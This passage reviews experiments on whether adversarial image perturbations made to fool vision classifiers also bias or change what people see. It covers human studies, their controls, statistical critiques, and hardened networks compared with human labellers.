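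People also made more mistakes with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one. The difference was clear for the pets and vegetables and borderline for the spiders and snakes. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in the same experiment, the upright perturbation raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). That interval may be too narrow, because the analysis appears to count 91 combinations of person and task as independent, although only 38 people took part.

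The flipped control can't fully rule out lost quality as a cause of errors, because an attack may put its noise on details that distinguish a dog from a cat, such as the muzzle, while the flipped noise falls somewhere less important. Veerabadran and colleagues raised this objection and tested it by giving 50 people the cat and dog task with no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one, so hidden details may explain part of the original result. Given time, people still chose the right animal in more than 86% of cases, despite the large perturbation.

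Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem with another control, a set of trials in which neither answer was correct. A viewer might see an image of an aeroplane, perturbed towards "dog" by up to 40 steps, and have to answer "cat" or "dog". If the noise only hid parts of the aeroplane, people would have no reason to prefer either animal. They chose the attack's target significantly more than half the time in all three groups of images, so the perturbation must have contained some information about the target class that people could use.

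Elsayed and colleagues also considered whether they had fooled their hurried viewers or had turned the picture into something else. They argue that the class hadn't changed and the hurried viewers were wrong, because people with unlimited time generally still gave the original label. This argument uses unhurried viewers as the standard, so it would fail if the unhurried viewers changed their answer too.

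### Choosing between two altered copies

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much smaller perturbations, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps out of 255. Participants saw two altered copies of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a named class. The images stayed on the screen until they answered. Both copies showed the same object, so recognising it didn't help with the choice.

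The table describes three versions of the experiment. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the share of choices that matched the networks' predictions, averaged over the four budgets. Guessing would give 50%.

| The two copies | Remaining weakness | Participants | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like to networks, and the same cat made less so | The attack might only sharpen or blur the cat | 389 | 53–55% |
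| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and a copy with that perturbation mirrored left to right | One copy may look more distorted | 396 | 55–57% |
| An object perturbed towards one class, and a copy perturbed towards another | The question is strange, since neither copy resembles either class | 389 | 55–57% |

The last version best separates a push towards a class from a loss of quality. The researchers asked two questions about the same pair, for example which copy looked more like a cat and which looked more like a truck. Someone who always chose the cleaner copy would give the same answer to both questions, but people's choices shifted with the question. For the mirrored version, a further control showed that the attacked copy did look more distorted, but that people weren't choosing on that basis.

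The bias grew with the budget but was always small. At a budget of 2 steps, people in the last version made the predicted choice 52% of the time, while a network that the attack hadn't used did so 85.3% of the time. People averaged about 56% over all four budgets, which implies about 57% for the three larger ones if all four had the same number of trials.

A simple model helps interpret these percentages. Suppose that the perturbation decides a share $q$ of the choices and a coin toss decides the rest:

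$$P(\text{predicted choice}) = q + \frac{1-q}{2} = \frac{1+q}{2}$$

A rate of 52% then means that the perturbation determined one in 25 choices, and a rate of 57% means about one in seven.

These changes bias people's choices without making them misrecognise the images. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people single altered images and asked what they contained, people made relatively few errors even at 16 steps. In a later account, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) say that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. Someone can recognise a vase and still be slightly more likely than not to pick the copy that networks classify as a cat.

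Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks respond to the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images. Their main evidence is that the effect occurs with different network designs. People made the predicted choice 51.5% of the time with perturbations from convolutional networks and 52.5% with those from self-attention networks, the design behind vision transformers. Convolutional networks are partly modelled on the primate visual system, but self-attention networks are not, so a resemblance to that system can't be the main cause of the effect.

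The design still affected how strongly people responded. When 396 people compared the two kinds of perturbation at 16 steps, they chose the self-attention version about 60% to 63% of the time. Those perturbations contained more edges, and people tended, though weakly (correlation 0.16), to choose the copy whose perturbation had stronger edges. The experiments count against an explanation based on convolution alone, but they don't isolate image statistics as the cause, because models of both designs learned from the same photographs. A more direct test would keep the design fixed and change the training photographs.

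### Guessing the classifier's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to predict a classifier's mistakes. They told participants that a machine had given each picture a surprising label, and asked them to work out what the label was. Many of the pictures were the abstract patterns by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune that networks confidently label as objects. Others were altered digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with a misleading texture. Participants had no time limit.

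Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants matched the network more often than chance. Between 81% and 98% of participants did so in each of the eight experiments. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) recalculated the results as the average share of pictures on which a participant and the network agreed.

| Pictures | Options | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
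|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Abstract patterns, "What is this?" | 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static | Eight pictures to match to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | Nine digits, without the original | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
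| Photographs with a noisy patch | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered objects | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most when there are 48 labels. A participant who matched the network on just two of 48 pictures counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues point out that blindfolded participants would then appear to agree at a rate of

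$$P(K \ge 2) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(K = 1) \approx 0.26 + 0.19 = 0.45$$

where $K$ is the number of matches from random guessing. Not one of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the network on half the pictures.

Agreement also varied widely between pictures. One "abstract" pattern looks like a chain-link fence, which was the network's label for it, while agreement on 21 of the 48 pictures was at or below chance. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people often used colour or rough shape to rule out implausible options. For example, a glowing orange curve that a network classifies as "volcano" is easy to match if none of the other options is orange or curved.

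They tested this on ten of the pictures, with four labels for each and two groups of 100 people. When the alternative labels were chosen at random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives shared a visible feature with the picture, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for the orange curve, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers picked these alternatives by eye because they were hard to rule out, so 28.5% is how far agreement can fall, not its typical level. The network chose from all 1,000 labels and was still more than 99% confident.

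Agreement also depended on which pictures were shown. Other participants had picked the most and least convincing of five patterns for each label. Agreement was well above chance for the most convincing patterns and below chance for the least convincing. With new static images that Dujmović and colleagues generated, people performed at chance overall, and they did not do significantly better on any single image.

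They also chose patterns that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. When choosing between competing labels, two networks agreed more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time. A pattern can therefore transfer well between networks without meaning anything to people.

This criticism doesn't overturn Zhou and Firestone's finding that people can often do better than chance, or their suggestion that some adversarial images share visible features with the class that the network assigns. But the evidence doesn't show broad agreement between people and networks about what these images depict. Zhou and Firestone thought it unlikely that participants truly recognised most of the images, and compared the effect to seeing a dog in a cloud without believing that it is a dog.

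In the digit task, participants could not choose the original digit, so even perfect agreement with the network would not have shown that anyone misread a digit. Zhou and Firestone also doubted that people could see a gibbon in the famous altered panda, whose perturbation is far fainter than those they tested.

### Perturbations made with hardened networks

Some perturbations change the category that people report. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) computed perturbations on hardened ResNet-50 networks and, for comparison, on a standard ResNet-50.

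The 119 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, saw each image for 200 milliseconds with no pattern after it. They then had unlimited time to choose one of nine animal categories. The researchers corrected for inattentive answers by measuring how often each person misidentified a plain triangle or circle.

At an $L_2$ distance of up to 30 from the source, perturbations from the standard network had almost no effect on what people recognised. With perturbations from a network trained to resist changes of up to 3.0, people did not name the original animal in about 90% of reports. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. The effects changed little across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing doesn't explain them.

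Two comparisons show that lost quality isn't the main reason recognition changes. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that random noise up to the same distance of 30 doesn't change the category people report. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, within the same limit, didn't make people report that animal. So two images can have the same PSNR even though most people recognise the source in only one of them.

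Gaziv and colleagues call these perturbations low-norm because the typical distance between two unrelated ImageNet photographs is about 130. They are not small in the sense of being hard to see. Their images contain 150,528 numbers, so a distance of 30 corresponds to a typical change of

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \times 255 \approx 20$$

steps per number, and a PSNR of 22.2 dB. A viewer who compared such an image with its source would almost certainly notice the difference.

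The nine fixed answers may also exaggerate how well people recognised the target. When the attack started from pure noise instead of a photograph, people chose the target category 70% of the time, even though many of those images didn't look convincing. Participants couldn't answer that they saw no animal. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes an experiment with a "Cannot tell" button, which separates recognition from lucky guesses on heavily altered images. Adding that option would make the 60% figure easier to interpret. This problem affects the 90% figure less, because the original category was always among the answers and people mostly rejected it.

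### Whether a small bound keeps the label

Gaziv and colleagues show that adversarial changes within an $L_2$ distance of 30 can alter what people recognise in many photographs, although people still recognise the photographs correctly despite random noise of that size.

The largest safe bound could be well below 30. Hardened networks only approximate human vision, so they may miss smaller perturbations that would change people's answers. But these results don't show that the usual bounds are unsafe. Changing every number in an image of this size by 4/255 gives a distance of 6.1, and a change of 8/255 gives 12.2. Many transfer attacks use a budget of 16/255, which allows a distance of up to 24.3, much closer to the range where Gaziv and colleagues found large effects.

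Evidence on smaller budgets is less systematic. Earlier relabelling experiments found changed labels within norm bounds. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that attacks within a budget of 8/255 on small CIFAR-100 photographs "not infrequently" also changed how people saw them. This was an informal observation about one type of defended model, so it gives no reliable rate.

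The risk that an attack changes what people recognise depends on which classifier it targets. Perturbations computed on a standard network can be as large as those in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment without changing people's answers. Many of those changes do not affect a hardened classifier, so an attack has to add features that the classifier associates with another animal. People may see these features too, as in some of Hameed and György's attacks on a defended classifier. Evaluators therefore need new human labels most when they attack hardened classifiers and allow large perturbations.

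People can also recognise an object despite a conspicuous change. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a test that laid geometric masks over photographs, using settings that had produced the highest attack success rates on some models. Six people chose from ten classes and named the object correctly more than 93% of the time at every difficulty level. However, the sample is tiny and the classes are easy to tell apart.

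### Where people and hardened networks disagree

Later studies have used hardened networks to influence people's judgments in other ways. *L-WISE* (2024) reverses the attack by raising the network's score for the correct class, which made images easier for people to recognise. The network's score for the unmodified image also predicted which images people would get wrong. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generates more natural-looking images that networks are uncertain or disagree about, using a diffusion model, and uses them to shift people's judgments.

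Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested how closely hardened networks match human labellers. They took four hardened ImageNet classifiers and searched an image generator for pictures to which two of them confidently gave different labels, such as lion and race car. Sixty people chose between the two labels and rated their confidence, with no time limit. Ten people judged each of the 1,008 pictures.

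Each classifier agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of its own disputed pictures. By comparison, a person's choice matched the majority answer of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when people said they were certain, their agreement with the classifiers stayed near 50%.

The average of 50% follows from the design, because anyone who agrees with one of two opposed classifiers must disagree with the other. The classifiers' individual scores are informative, however, and none stood out. In simulations by Reznik and colleagues, a classifier that categorised pictures as people do would have scored about 86% to 88% on its own disputed pictures, and its rivals would have scored lower as a result.

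Seventeen other hardened classifiers give a fairer estimate of how often such classifiers agree with people, because they weren't used to make the pictures. They matched individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants matched each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers that resisted attacks better didn't agree with people significantly more often.

Reznik and colleagues' pictures were not small alterations of photographs, so their findings don't contradict those of Gaziv and colleagues. A hardened network can find changes that alter what people see even if its boundary between two classes differs from people's. Its classifications are therefore not a safe substitute for human labels for checking whether an attack has preserved what a picture shows.
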